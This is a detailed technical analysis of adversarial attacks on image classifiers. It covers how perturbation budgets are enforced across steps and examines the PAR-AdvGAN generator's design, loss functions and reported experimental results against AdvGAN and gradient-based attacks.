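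xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + (ε/T) · sign(gₜ₊₁)

By the triangle inequality, T steps of at most ε/T cannot move the image further than ε from its starting point, so the attack stays within the budget without clipping. For an L₂ budget, Dong and colleagues replace sign(g) with g/‖g‖₂, which always has length 1.

A generator's raw output can be any size, so an attacker must bound it before dividing the budget. Baronov, Vorobev and colleagues (2026), in *GENADA*, a generator-based attack on time series, use the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, which turns any number into one between −1 and 1:

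xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + (ε/T) · tanh(G(xₜ))

With ε = 0.3 and T = 5, no value can change by more than 0.06 per step. A raw output of 0.5 changes a value by about 0.028, and a raw output of 50 changes it by almost exactly 0.06. Because tanh acts on each value separately, this guarantees an L∞ budget.

In one version of their attack, Baronov and colleagues keep tanh throughout and do not clip. In another, they train with tanh but later replace it with the sign function, so that every value moves by the full ε/T, and they clip around x₀. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* also clips around x₀ and uses gradient steps of ε/T. In exact arithmetic, clipping to the budget is redundant in both attacks that clip, because the step size already guarantees the limit.

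With a divided budget, the attack does not need to keep a copy of x₀. But it must start at x₀, since a random start up to ε away could take the total to 2ε. The attacker must also fix the number of steps in advance. If an attack planned for five steps of 0.06 continues for two more, the limit rises from 0.3 to 0.42. An attacker who does not know how many steps will be necessary could start with a cap of 0.15 and halve it at each step. The total would then stay below 0.3 however long the attack ran, but the later steps would soon be too small to matter.

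### What each limit costs

The limits affect the same sequence of pushes differently. Suppose the generator pushes a pixel up by 10 three times and then down by 10, and the budget is 16. Under the divided budget, the attack takes four steps of 4 in the same directions. The table gives the pixel's distance from its clean value after each step.

| Limit | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
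| Cap of 16 on each step, or projection around xₜ₋₁ | 10 | 20 | 30 | 20 |
| Projection around x₀ after each step | 10 | 16 | 16 | 6 |
| Projection around x₀ after the last step only | 10 | 20 | 30 | 16 |
| Steps of ε/T | 4 | 8 | 12 | 8 |

(In practice, the generator would see different images in each row and might therefore push in different directions.)

An attack that divides its distance budget among several steps falls short of the full budget whenever some steps move a value in opposite directions. With ε = 0.3 and five steps of 0.06, one reversed step at any point leaves the value 0.18 from where it started, because it cancels one of the other four. Two reversed steps leave the value only 0.06 away.

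Projection allows longer steps, which can make up for an early reversal. If the steps are 0.1 and only the second is reversed, the value moves to 0.1, 0, 0.1, 0.2 and finally 0.3, which is the full budget. Kurakin and colleagues chose enough steps for BIM to reach the edge of the budget region, and this leaves some room for reversals. For ε = 8 they take ten steps of size 1, so a pixel can reverse once at any step except the last and still finish at the limit.

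*How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* reports that some standard step sizes for PGD left the perturbations well short of ε, which made it hard to study how success depended on the budget. It therefore sets the step size by treating the attack as a random walk, in which T steps of length η typically cover a distance of η√T. For an L₂ budget this suggests steps of ε/√T, which the paper then doubles. With 25 steps, each has length 0.4ε, ten times as long as if ε were divided equally among them. The paper acknowledges that the steps almost certainly do not behave like a random walk, but projection keeps the perturbation within ε regardless. Without projection, 25 parallel steps would carry the image 10ε from x₀.

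The drawback of projection is that it can cancel later steps. Once a pixel has reached its upper limit, pushing it higher has no effect. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, describes PGD as usually travelling along the boundary of the budget region, so the attack can keep changing the image but cannot use the part of a step that points outwards.

L₂ projection also shrinks the changes from earlier steps. Suppose the budget is 5 and each step has norm 5, at right angles to the displacement so far. From the second step onwards, the displacement has norm 7.1 before projection, so projection divides the whole displacement by √2. After five steps, the first step's contribution has fallen from 5 to 1.25. Further passes replace much of the earlier perturbation instead of adding to it. An L∞ clip does not shrink earlier changes in this way, because it treats each pixel separately.

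If a generator may run an unknown number of times, projection around x₀ after every step is probably the best choice because it doesn't depend on the number of steps. A divided budget makes more sense when the number of steps is fixed and the generator's outputs mostly agree, or when x₀ is no longer available. Projection can make training harder. If a proposed value lies beyond the L∞ limit, a slightly larger or smaller push produces the same clipped value, so the classifier's loss provides no gradient through that pixel at that step. With tanh, the gradient becomes very small for large outputs but never reaches zero in exact arithmetic.

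## Training a generator to stay near the original: the PAR-AdvGAN design

Projection corrects an image after the generator has moved it. PAR-AdvGAN also tries to train the generator to make changes that keep the image near x₀ in the first place. Zhang and colleagues base the design on three requirements, which they call propositions although they do not prove them:

1. The generator should receive information about the clean image x₀.
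2. Its training inputs should include many images that are not clean, particularly ones that arise during the attack.
3. The generator should keep the altered image close to x₀ throughout the attack.

The first two address their criticism that AdvGAN treats each altered image as an independent instance, and the third addresses the missing distance limit. PAR-AdvGAN stands for Progressive Auto-Regression AdvGAN. "Auto-regression" means that each output becomes the next input, and "progressive" refers to the gradual build-up of the perturbation. The method is unrelated to Progressive GAN, which trains a generator's layers separately.

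### Giving the generator the clean image

Zhang and colleagues widen the generator's first layer to six input channels so that it accepts the current image xₜ₋₁ stacked with the clean image x₀, each of which has a red, a green and a blue channel. The generator then outputs the step perturbation Pₜ = G(xₜ₋₁, x₀).

This arrangement puts the two values of each pixel side by side, so the first layer can easily compare them. If a pixel is 100 in the clean image and 108 in the current one, weights of 1 on the current value and −1 on the clean value give 8, the distance the pixel has moved. Two clean images that lead to the same x₁ can now receive different second perturbations, each of which could point back towards its own original.

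But the architecture does not make the generator use x₀. Training could set the weights on the three extra channels to zero, and the attack loss alone does not penalize distance from the clean image, so the first proposition needs the third.

It also needs the second. On the first pass xₜ₋₁ is x₀, so the generator receives the same image twice. Suppose a unit in the first layer weights a pixel's current value by a and its clean value by b. On the first pass only the sum a + b affects the output, and ordinary gradient descent changes a and b by equal amounts, so the difference a − b stays at its random starting value. That difference determines how the unit responds to a displacement from x₀. A generator trained on first passes alone would therefore respond more or less arbitrarily to displacement on the second pass, even with x₀ available.

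### Training on the generator's own outputs

Zhang and colleagues satisfy the second proposition by running the attack during training. Their algorithm repeats the following procedure for each batch of images:

1. Take n clean images with their correct labels m, and use the clean images as the current images.
2. Give the current and clean images to the generator, which outputs a perturbation Pₜ for each.
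3. Add Pₜ to the current image and clip the result, which gives xₜ.
4. Update the discriminator S_d times, so that it gets better at telling xₜ from a clean image.
5. Compute the generator's losses on xₜ and update the generator S_g times.
6. Make xₜ the current image and return to the second step, until the image has gone through T passes.

Training lasted 60 epochs, each covering all the batches. The algorithm returns the weights of both networks, but an attacker needs only the generator.

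Zhang and colleagues set T to 10 in their experiments, so the generator's current inputs in training were x₀ to x₉, of which only x₀ was clean. They then ran the trained generator for one, two or three passes, well within the range that training had covered.

The generator's weights change inside the loop over passes. With T = 10 and one update per pass (S_g = 1), each batch produces ten updates, so ten slightly different versions of the generator contribute to x₁₀. An attacker later uses the same version for every pass. This mismatch is probably minor, since the learning rate was 0.001 and fell to 0.0001 at the 50th epoch. The printed algorithm computes xₜ before the generator updates in each pass. If S_g were larger than 1, the code would need to recompute xₜ after each update, or later updates would use an outdated output.

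A more important detail is how far back the gradient reaches. Zhang and colleagues split the gradient of the attack loss with respect to the generator's weights θ into two factors:

∇_θ L_adv = ∂L_adv/∂(x + G(x)) · ∂G(x)/∂θ

The first factor describes how the loss responds to a change in the altered image, and the second how the perturbation responds to a change in the weights. On later passes, the current altered image replaces x. The derivation still treats x as a constant, although after the first pass it depends on the generator's earlier output. If the code does the same, training is greedy, because each pass is trained to lower only the loss immediately after it. Training then ignores how an early step affects later ones, whether by making them more effective or by leaving them an image already far from x₀.

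The same two factors appear in *GE-AdvGAN* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), an attack by several of the people who developed PAR-AdvGAN. To improve transfer to other classifiers, it replaces the first factor with the sign of a gradient averaged over noisy, frequency-altered copies of the image, while keeping AdvGAN's single pass. PAR-AdvGAN keeps the ordinary gradient but takes it at images further along the attack.

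### A comparison with imitation learning

Training on self-generated inputs resembles dataset aggregation, a method from imitation learning, in which a program learns to act by copying an expert. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced it in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2011). A driving program that learns from recordings of a good driver sees mostly the middle of the lane. When it drives, a small mistake takes it towards the edge, where it has few examples to copy and is likely to make a bigger mistake. In dataset aggregation, the program drives, the expert provides the right action for each situation it reaches, and the program trains again with these answers added to its data. In their analysis, the total error from plain copying can grow with the square of the number of steps, while dataset aggregation can keep it roughly proportional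 to the number of steps.

The clean images AdvGAN trains on are like the recordings from the middle of the lane. This analogy does not come from Zhang and colleagues, who cite auto-regressive generators of images and text as their inspiration.

PAR-AdvGAN needs no expert, because the losses can score any altered image. It also discards each altered image once the next pass has used it, whereas Ross and colleagues keep the examples from earlier versions of the program. The training images therefore always come from a recent generator, an advantage that Chen and colleagues also sought in Dual-Flow. However, the generator could get worse at handling images that its newer versions no longer produce. The guarantees of Ross and colleagues do not apply here, because they concern how well a program imitates an expert.

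### The losses

The discriminator minimises

L_D = (1 − Disc(x))² + Disc(xₜ)²

where x is a clean image. If it scores the clean image at 0.9 and the altered one at 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05.

Zhang and colleagues replaced AdvGAN's logarithms with squares because the gradient of log(1 − Disc) becomes very large when the score is close to 1, and they expected it to explode over repeated passes. The slope of that logarithm is −100 at a score of 0.99 and −1,000 at 0.999, while the slope of Disc² never exceeds 2. The argument is weaker if the score comes from a sigmoid, the function usually used to map a number into the range from 0 to 1. The sigmoid flattens as the logarithm steepens, so in exact arithmetic the slope of the logarithmic loss with respect to the sigmoid's input never exceeds 1 in magnitude. The squared loss is also not much of a departure in practice, because Xiao and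 colleagues used a squared-error variant in AdvGAN's experiments.

The generator has four losses:

| Loss | Formula | Low when |
|---|---|---|
| L_G | (1 − Disc(xₜ))² | the discriminator takes the altered image for a clean one |
| L_p | ‖Pₜ‖₂ | the latest step is small |
| L_d | ‖xₜ − x₀‖₂ | the altered image is close to the clean one |
| L_adv | −CrossEntropy(xₜ, m) | the classifier gives the correct label a low probability |

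Each update lowers the weighted sum L_G + λ₁L_p + λ₂L_d + λ₃L_adv.

The cross-entropy is −log p, where p is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label, so L_adv is log p. It is −0.1 when p is 0.9, −4.6 when p is 0.01 and −9.2 when p is 0.0001. Because the loss has no lower bound, it continues to reward larger changes long after the classifier has switched to a wrong label. Zhang and colleagues mention that the loss of Carlini and Wagner would also work. In the version that Xiao and colleagues used, the reward stops once a wrong label scores higher than the correct one, so the choice of loss could affect distortion considerably.

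L_G does little to keep an image near its original, x₀. The discriminator checks whether an image looks clean but does not receive x₀ for comparison, so a realistic image could still be far from x₀.

### Step size and total distance

On the first pass, L_p and L_d are equal unless clipping has altered the image, because x₁ = x₀ + P₁ and so the distance from x₀ is the norm of P₁. The loss then penalizes that norm with a combined weight of λ₁ + λ₂.

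The two losses begin to differ on the second pass. Suppose the first step on a two-pixel image was (3, 4), which has norm 5, and the second step also has norm 5.

| Second step | Direction | L_p | L_d |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | further away | 5 | 10 |
| (4, −3) | at right angles | 5 | 7.1 |
| (−3, −4) | straight back | 5 | 0 |

L_p does not distinguish between these steps, so on its own it would have the same weakness as AdvGAN's hinge loss. Only L_d measures the total distortion.

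Zhang and colleagues add L_p to prevent what they call "perturbation explosion", but L_p also discourages the generator from moving an image back towards the original, x₀. A short step of length s straight towards x₀ lowers L_d by s and raises L_p by s. Their weighted sum changes by (λ₁ − λ₂)s, so the step reduces it only if λ₂ is larger than λ₁. If λ₁ is larger and further changes would not improve the attack, the generator minimizes its loss by leaving the image where it is, however far that is from x₀.

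A short step at right angles to the existing displacement adds about λ₁s to the penalty, because L_d hardly changes at first. A step straight outwards adds (λ₁ + λ₂)s, the same as on the first pass. From the second pass onwards, sideways steps are therefore penalised less than the first step was. They still add up, as in the earlier right-angle case, and L_d increases only gradually as the distance accumulates.

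L_G, L_d and L_adv all depend on the clipped image, so none of them penalizes the part of a perturbation that clipping removes. L_p does, because it depends on the generator's raw output. It may therefore keep the generator's outputs within a range where the other losses can guide them.

### A price on distortion

Neither distance loss is squared, which affects how the two losses restrain an attack. The following argument is not in *PAR-AdvGAN* and relies only on the formulas above.

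An unsquared penalty grows by the same amount with each extra unit of distance, whether the image is 1 or 100 away from x₀, so it pulls the image back with constant force. Moving the image further lowers the total loss as long as the next unit of distance reduces the rest of the loss by more than it adds to the penalty. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with GE-AdvGAN+*, write AdvGAN's objective in a similar form, as a weighted norm minus a weighted attack loss, and explain that the weights balance the size of the perturbation against the attack's success.

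A squared penalty pulls harder toward the original input as distance grows. AdvGAN's hinge penalty exerts no pull up to its threshold c and a constant pull beyond it. The table gives the pull at several distances for three penalties of roughly comparable strength.

| Penalty | D = 2 | D = 5 | D = 10 | D = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsquared, 0.1 · D | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Squared, 0.01 · D² | 0.04 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
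| Hinge, 0.1 · max(0, D − 4) | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

If each unit of distance from x₀ improves the attack loss by 0.15, the squared penalty stops the image at a distance of 7.5. The unsquared and hinge penalties never stop it, because they add at most 0.1 per unit. If each unit improves the attack loss by only 0.05, the squared penalty stops the image at 2.5 and the hinge penalty stops it at 4, while the unsquared penalty keeps it at x₀.

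With cross-entropy, the attack loss can fall at a nearly constant rate as the perturbation grows. For a linear classifier with two labels, the loss falls very slowly while the classifier is confident of the right answer, faster as the answer changes, and then at a fixed rate. If that rate is higher than the rate at which the distance penalty rises, the total loss keeps falling with distance, and only some other limit can stop the perturbation from growing. Neural networks are not linear over long distances, and their attack loss presumably falls more slowly eventually. Still, combining an attack loss that has no lower bound with a penalty that rises at a constant rate is a poor way to control distortion. A squared penalty or an attack loss that stops falling once the attack succeeds would be safer.

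The published settings do not show how heavily PAR-AdvGAN penalized distance from the original input. The algorithm has three weights, but the settings list only a single λ of 1 for the main experiments on Inception-v3, and Zhang and colleagues do not say which weight it is. It is probably not the value of all three.

As a rough estimate, if the perturbation rate of 8.29 after one pass is an average change on the 0–255 scale, the L₂ distance on the 0–1 scale is at least 16.8. With all three weights at 1, the first step would add at least 33.7 to the loss, because the distance counts once through L_p and once through L_d. The discriminator's loss can offset at most 1 of this. To offset the rest, the classifier's probability for the correct label would have to fall to around 10⁻¹⁴, far below what a successful attack needs. The estimate depends on the pixel scale and on whether the code averages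 the norm over pixels, so it mainly shows that we can infer little from a λ of 1 about how strongly the penalty acted.

### What a distance penalty cannot ensure

L_d is a soft constraint, like AdvGAN's hinge loss, and does not guarantee that any single image will stay close to the original. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless describe it as stringent, and under the third proposition the generator is supposed to "enforce constraints" on distance.

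An unsquared penalty also ignores how distortion is spread across a batch. Moving ten images by 5 each gives an average distance of 5, and so does moving one image by 50 and the other nine by 0. A squared penalty would be ten times as large in the second case. If one image is unusually hard to attack but large changes to it eventually succeed, PAR-AdvGAN's losses could let the generator move that image very far. An attacker relies on the generator behaving much the same way on new images as it did in training.

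The generator is also trained for only ten passes, on images x₀ to x₉, so an eleventh pass would start from a kind of image it has not handled before. If it has learned to settle at a distance where the distance penalty balances the adversarial gain, further passes may change little. But the losses do not cover passes beyond the tenth, and the generator does not receive the pass number as input. An attacker who wants to run it indefinitely would still need projection around x₀.

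The penalty can shape the direction of the generator's steps, whereas projection only cuts back what the generator produces. With L_d in its loss and x₀ among its inputs, the generator can learn to favor changes that fool the classifier at a short distance from x₀, and to reverse earlier changes that no longer help. An attack can use both, with the penalty encouraging small changes and projection setting the maximum distance.

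How much each part of the design contributes is unknown. Zhang and colleagues varied λ at two values of eps in their ablation experiment, but did not remove the second input, the multi-pass training or either distance loss.

### The unexplained eps setting

PAR-AdvGAN may also have used a hard limit, since its experiments set eps to 16 for attacks on Inception-v3 or Inception-v4 and to 20 for attacks on Inception-ResNet-v2. But the algorithm has no eps parameter. Its listed inputs are the networks, the labels, the batch size, the number of passes, the learning rates and the three loss weights.

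Zhang and colleagues include the usual budget ε in their definition of the problem, but none of the four losses can enforce it. If eps is that ε, the clip is the obvious place to apply it, though they don't specify the clip's range or centre.

Two other papers from the same circle of researchers support this reading but don't confirm it. Zhu and colleagues define ε in the same way and elsewhere divide it by 255, which suggests that they measure it on the 0–255 pixel scale. Jin and colleagues write a clip with both the clean image and ε as subscripts, which makes clear that it is centred on the clean image. But they apply this clip in gradient attacks such as BIM, whose gradients they use to train a generator, and not to the generator's own output.

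The reported distortions also suggest that eps acted as a limit. In the ablation on Inception-v3, cutting λ from 1 to 0.5 with eps at 20 raised the lowest perturbation rate only from 11.66 to 11.75. Cutting eps from 20 to 16 with λ at 1 lowered it from 11.66 to 8.95. If λ controlled distortion, halving it should have had a larger effect. The evidence is inconclusive, because Zhang and colleagues grouped these results by perturbation rate, which would tend to make the figures for different λ similar.

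Even if eps was a hard limit, the paper does not make clear whether it applied to the total change xₜ − x₀ or to each perturbation Pₜ. In the first case, L_d would influence only how much of the allowed change the generator used. In the second, three passes could move a pixel by 48, and keeping the image near x₀ would depend mostly on L_d. The reported distortion is compatible with both. Zhang and colleagues released their code, and the line that applies the clip should show which limit they used.

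## Experiments on images: distortion and attack success in PAR-AdvGAN

Zhang and colleagues measured how far PAR-AdvGAN moved photographs from the originals, and how often the altered photographs fooled classifiers that the generator had not trained against. Both figures rose with each pass. The distortion grew by only 10% to 21% between the first pass and the third, whereas three identical steps with no limit would have tripled it. But the researchers did not run a generator without PAR-AdvGAN's safeguards for the same number of passes, so the experiments don't show which part of the design, if any, kept the growth small.

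The paper appeared in the 2025 proceedings of ECML PKDD, a large European conference on machine learning and data mining, and its preprint listing mentions a best paper award there.

### How the tests worked

The test images were 1,000 ImageNet-compatible photographs from a 2017 competition on adversarial attacks. In each experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained a generator to fool one classifier, the source model, and then tested the altered images on other classifiers, the target models. The source model in the main experiments was Inception-v3, Inception-v4 or Inception-ResNet-v2, which are related convolutional networks. Two further experiments used ResNet-50, another convolutional network, and ViT-B/16, a vision transformer with a very different architecture.

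Three of the target classifiers had been trained on adversarial examples to make them harder to fool, and the rest were undefended. All the results concern transfer. The tables omit the success rate against the source model, which the generator was trained to fool, so they do not show whether a second pass helps against it.

In the main experiments, Zhang and colleagues tested PAR-AdvGAN's generators after one, two and three passes. They compared them with AdvGAN, the main baseline, at three values of eps, and with seven gradient attacks, each at three budgets chosen to give roughly similar distortion.

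The success rate formula does not exclude images that the target mislabelled before the attack. With 1,000 images, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so small differences on a single target could be due to sampling error. The tables give one figure per setting, with no error bars.

### What the perturbation rate probably measures

Zhang and colleagues refer readers to an appendix for the formulas for their measures, but the appendix covers only success and speed, not the perturbation rate.

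FGSM's results at other limits support reading the perturbation rate as an average change per pixel. With limits of 9, 10, 11, 12 and 13 on the 0–255 scale, its rates were 8.79, 9.74, 10.69, 11.64 and 12.58, a slight decline from 97.7% to 96.8% of the limit. An average would show this decline if Zhang and colleagues measured it after clipping to the pixel range, because larger steps push more pixels past black or white. A root-mean-square change would show much the same pattern, so the rate could be either.

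Matching attacks on their average change is much fairer than giving each the same L∞ limit when some use only half of it, but it leaves other kinds of distortion unmatched. If the perturbation rate is the average absolute change and eps is a hard limit, PAR-AdvGAN's images after one pass on Inception-v3 had an average change of 8.29 and a largest possible change of 16. Their root-mean-square change could then be anything from 8.29, if every pixel moved equally, to √(16 × 8.29) = 11.5, if about half the pixels moved by 16 and the rest did not change. For FGSM with a limit of 9, the same calculation gives a range of only 8.79 to 8.89. PAR-AdvGAN could therefore have up to about 30% more L₂ distortion than FGSM despite its lower perturbation rate.

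### Distortion and success over three passes

The table gives the perturbation rate and the mean success rate over all targets. Inception-ResNet-v2 had eight targets as a source model, and the other two source models had seven each.

| Source model | Measure | 1 pass | 2 passes | 3 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | Perturbation rate | 8.29 | 9.27 | 9.95 |
| | Mean success | 55.6% | 66.5% | 72.8% |
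| Inception-v4 | Perturbation rate | 9.55 | 11.05 | 11.60 |
| | Mean success | 47.4% | 59.2% | 63.7% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | Perturbation rate | 9.85 | 10.59 | 10.83 |
| | Mean success | 52.2% | 55.5% | 57.2% |

Attack success rose at both the second and the third pass for each of the 22 source-target pairs behind these averages. Sampling error is very unlikely to explain such a consistent rise.

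Distortion grew less with each additional pass. On Inception-v4, the second pass added 1.49 to the perturbation rate and the third added 0.56. On Inception-ResNet-v2, the additions were 0.74 and 0.24. If further additions kept shrinking in the same proportion, the rate would level off at about 11.5 on Inception-v3, 11.9 on Inception-v4 and 11.0 on Inception-ResNet-v2. Two additions are too few to establish this pattern, so the projections mainly show that the published figures are compatible with a ceiling. A run of ten passes would test this while staying within the range the generator was trained on. An appendix plots an experiment on the number of iterations, but without a table or discussion.

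There is some reason to doubt that the slow growth came only from pixels reaching a hard limit. Pixels had more room to move on Inception-ResNet-v2, where eps was 20, than on Inception-v3, where it was 16. Yet the average perturbation almost stopped growing at 54% of the limit on Inception-ResNet-v2, while on Inception-v3 it was still rising noticeably at 62%. Perhaps the distance losses limited growth more on Inception-ResNet-v2, or the generator reversed more of its earlier changes there. The averages alone are not enough to tell which.

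With ResNet-50 as the source model, the three perturbation rates were 8.24, 9.10 and 10.37, so the increase grew from 0.86 to 1.27 instead of shrinking. With ViT-B/16, the rates were 10.21, 11.12 and 12.01, and the two increases were nearly equal. Zhang and colleagues do not list the settings for these two source models. If the three rates again correspond to one, two and three passes, distortion was not levelling off with either model.

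### More passes or more distortion?

In each extra pass, the generator produced a new perturbation based on the altered image, which also moved that image further from the original. Either effect could have raised the success rate. No PAR-AdvGAN experiment holds distortion fixed while varying the number of passes, so we cannot determine from these results how much each effect contributed.

The gains in attack success are consistent with greater distortion explaining most of them. On Inception-v4, success rose by 7.9 percentage points per unit of perturbation rate at the second pass and by 8.0 at the third. On Inception-v3, it rose by 11.1 and 9.3. If the third pass had made better use of the same distortion, the gain per unit would have risen, but it barely changed on Inception-v4 and fell on Inception-v3. On Inception-ResNet-v2 it rose from 4.5 to 6.9, but the third pass changed the distortion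 so little there that the ratio is unreliable.

Larger perturbations also help attacks with a fixed number of passes, as Poursaeed and colleagues found with their one-pass generator. In the experiments on Inception-v3, the effect was small for gradient attacks and very large for AdvGAN:

| Attack | Increase in perturbation rate | Increase in mean success |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1.90 | 2.7 points |
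| BIM | 1.50 | 3.9 points |
| AdvGAN, one pass | 1.85 | 32.8 points |
| PAR-AdvGAN, one to three passes | 1.67 | 17.3 points |

AdvGAN gained nearly twice as much as PAR-AdvGAN without any extra passes. PAR-AdvGAN may therefore have gained more than FGSM and BIM because generators benefit more from additional distortion, rather than because of its extra passes. But AdvGAN's gain is hard to interpret, because its results vary across eps values in ways that distortion does not explain. With Inception-v4 as the source, its mean success was 35.5% at eps 12, 57.4% at eps 18 and 49.4% at eps 14, with perturbation rates of 9.64, 11.67 and 12.11 respectively. The generator with the limit of 14 changed its images more than the one with the limit of 18. Differences between training runs probably contribute to this variation.

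To separate the two explanations, an attacker could multiply the total displacement after three passes, x₃ − x₀, by 0.83, which would bring PAR-AdvGAN's perturbation rate on Inception-v3 back to 8.29. If the scaled-down perturbations still succeeded much more than 55.6% of the time, the extra passes would have found a better direction. If they succeeded about as often, the extra passes would have done little besides make the perturbation larger. The reverse test would enlarge the one-pass perturbation by a fifth and clip it to the same limit.

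### Comparison with AdvGAN at similar distortion

The three settings of AdvGAN do not always produce distortion similar to that of the corresponding PAR-AdvGAN settings, so comparing them in order can mislead. The next table instead pairs results with the closest perturbation rates, shown in brackets. It omits Inception-ResNet-v2 because AdvGAN's rates for that model appear to be wrong.

| Source model | PAR-AdvGAN | AdvGAN | Difference |
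|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 55.6% (8.29) | 31.0% (8.41) | 24.5 points |
| Inception-v3 | 72.8% (9.95) | 58.0% (9.88) | 14.9 points |
| Inception-v4 | 47.4% (9.55) | 35.5% (9.64) | 11.9 points |
| Inception-v4 | 63.7% (11.60) | 57.4% (11.67) | 6.3 points |
| ResNet-50 | 48.2% (8.24) | 22.8% (8.32) | 25.4 points |
| ResNet-50 | 63.8% (10.37) | 17.3% (10.40) | 46.5 points |
| ViT-B/16 | 78.6% (11.12) | 68.7% (11.30) | 9.9 points |
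| ViT-B/16 | 81.6% (12.01) | 77.5% (12.25) | 4.2 points |

PAR-AdvGAN did better than AdvGAN in every row, usually with slightly less distortion. This is good evidence that its trained generators beat AdvGAN's in the same experiments.

This result is poor evidence that repeating the attack gave PAR-AdvGAN its advantage. In the first and third rows, PAR-AdvGAN ran only once, like AdvGAN, and its advantage was larger than after three passes on the same source model. On these two models, then, something about the training made the generator better at a single pass. The ten training passes might have improved it by exposing it to ten different versions of each image. The distance losses might also have helped, by training it to fool the classifier with less distortion. The second input, x₀, is a less likely explanation, because on the first pass it is identical to the current image.

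Zhang and colleagues also used different settings for the two methods. The loss weight λ was 0.1 for AdvGAN and 1 for PAR-AdvGAN, and the eps limit ranged from 10 to 18 for AdvGAN on the first two models but was 16 throughout for PAR-AdvGAN. On Inception-v3, AdvGAN's average change was 8.41 under its lowest limit of 10, so most of its pixels must have changed by close to the limit. PAR-AdvGAN reached nearly the same average under a limit of 16, so it could concentrate its changes where they had the most effect. This may partly explain the 24.5-point gap in the first row.

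AdvGAN's results on ResNet-50 suggest that its training failed. Its attack success rate fell to 17.3% at its highest distortion, below the 21.1% that FGSM achieved with a single gradient step at about the same distortion. Better tuning would presumably have narrowed the gap.

AdvGAN won some comparisons. In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues attacked the undefended Inception-ResNet-v2 at nominal perturbation rates of 8, 9 and 10.

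| Source model | Attack | Rate 8 | Rate 9 | Rate 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | AdvGAN | 13.9% | 38.9% | 43.2% |
| | PAR-AdvGAN | 27.1% | 35.2% | 41.4% |
| Inception-v4 | AdvGAN | 6.1% | 9.6% | 15.9% |
| | PAR-AdvGAN | 21.4% | 30.8% | 34.7% |

With Inception-v3 as the source, AdvGAN was ahead at the two higher distortions, although the preprint shows PAR-AdvGAN's whole row in bold. AdvGAN's leads of 3.7 and 1.8 points could be due to chance, since the standard error of the difference is about 2.2 points if the two sets of results are treated as independent. PAR-AdvGAN led by 13.2 points at the lowest distortion, where it ran only once.

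This test's results are also surprising when compared with the main results. With Inception-v3 as the source model, PAR-AdvGAN fooled the undefended Inception-ResNet-v2 less often than a version trained on adversarial examples, which it fooled 28.0%, 39.0% and 46.5% of the time. Adversarial training normally makes a classifier harder to fool, and it did so against AdvGAN with the same source model. The preprint does not comment on the reversal.

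### Comparison with gradient attacks

Four of the gradient attacks are variants of FGSM designed to transfer better. MI-FGSM adds momentum. DI-FGSM randomly resizes the image before computing the gradient, and TI-FGSM smooths the gradient so that the perturbation depends less on exact pixel positions. SINI-FGSM combines a form of momentum with gradients from darker copies of the image. The table gives the mean success of the main competing attacks at the highest of the three distortion settings.

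| Attack | Inception-v3 | Inception-v4 | Inception-ResNet-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAR-AdvGAN | 72.8% | 63.7% | 57.2% |
| AdvGAN | 63.8% | 49.4% | 73.7% |
| SINI-FGSM | 42.9% | 51.7% | 57.2% |
| TI-FGSM | 40.9% | 47.2% | 54.1% |
| DI-FGSM | 41.5% | 43.9% | 50.2% |
| BIM | 32.3% | 32.8% | 35.9% |
| FGSM | 21.6% | 20.7% | 17.4% |

PAR-AdvGAN's lead over gradient attacks is clear on Inception-v3, smaller on Inception-v4 and absent on Inception-ResNet-v2, where SINI-FGSM's average over the three settings was 0.02 points higher, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. On Inception-v3, PAR-AdvGAN averaged 65.0%, about 14 points more than the best competitor, AdvGAN, at 50.9%. Zhang and colleagues report a lead of 24.6 points, but they treat DI-FGSM, which averaged 40.4%, as the best competing attack.

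TI-FGSM often did better against the three defended classifiers. With Inception-ResNet-v2 as the source, it fooled them 45.4% of the time on average at the highest setting, compared with 28.3% for PAR-AdvGAN. With Inception-v4 as the source, Zhang and colleagues describe the gap on two of them as slight, but on one of those two, a version of Inception-v3, TI-FGSM led by 33.6% to 13.0% at the first setting and by 39.7% to 20.2% at the third. They attribute TI-FGSM's advantage to its continued access to the source model's gradient for each image, which a trained generator does not use. That may be part of the reason, but the other gradient attacks had the same access, and most did worse than TI-FGSM on these classifiers.

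Doing without gradients does make PAR-AdvGAN fast:

| Attack | Inception-v3 | Inception-v4 | Inception-ResNet-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAR-AdvGAN | 335.5 | 291.3 | 332.8 |
| FGSM | 176.5 | 116.7 | 76.1 |
| MI-FGSM | 42.7 | 26.0 | 16.4 |
| BIM | 10.6 | 6.5 | 4.1 |
| PGD | 5.5 | 3.3 | 2.1 |

The figures are images per second on a single high-end graphics card and exclude training time. PAR-AdvGAN's speed hardly depends on the source model, while gradient attacks slow down as the source model gets larger.

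Zhang and colleagues do not say how many passes they used when they measured 335.5 images a second, and they did not time AdvGAN. If they timed a single pass, three passes would process about 112 images a second, which would still be more than ten times as fast as BIM but slower than FGSM on Inception-v3.

### Tests of the loss weight

Zhang and colleagues describe λ as important for controlling the size of the perturbation, but the full results of the ablation on Inception-v3 do not support this.

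| eps | λ | Lowest rate | Middle rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.5 | 11.75 | 12.56 | 12.89 |
| 20 | 0.8 | 11.55 | 12.59 | 12.90 |
| 20 | 1 | 11.66 | 12.45 | 12.81 |
| 16 | 0.8 | 9.40 | 10.60 | 11.20 |
| 16 | 1 | 8.95 | 10.88 | 11.40 |

At an eps of 20, changing λ moved the rates by at most 0.2 and in no consistent direction. At an eps of 16, raising λ from 0.8 to 1 lowered the first rate but raised the other two. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a λ of 0.8 gives the best transfer at high distortion and a λ of 1 at low distortion. They plot the success rates behind this conclusion but do not tabulate them.

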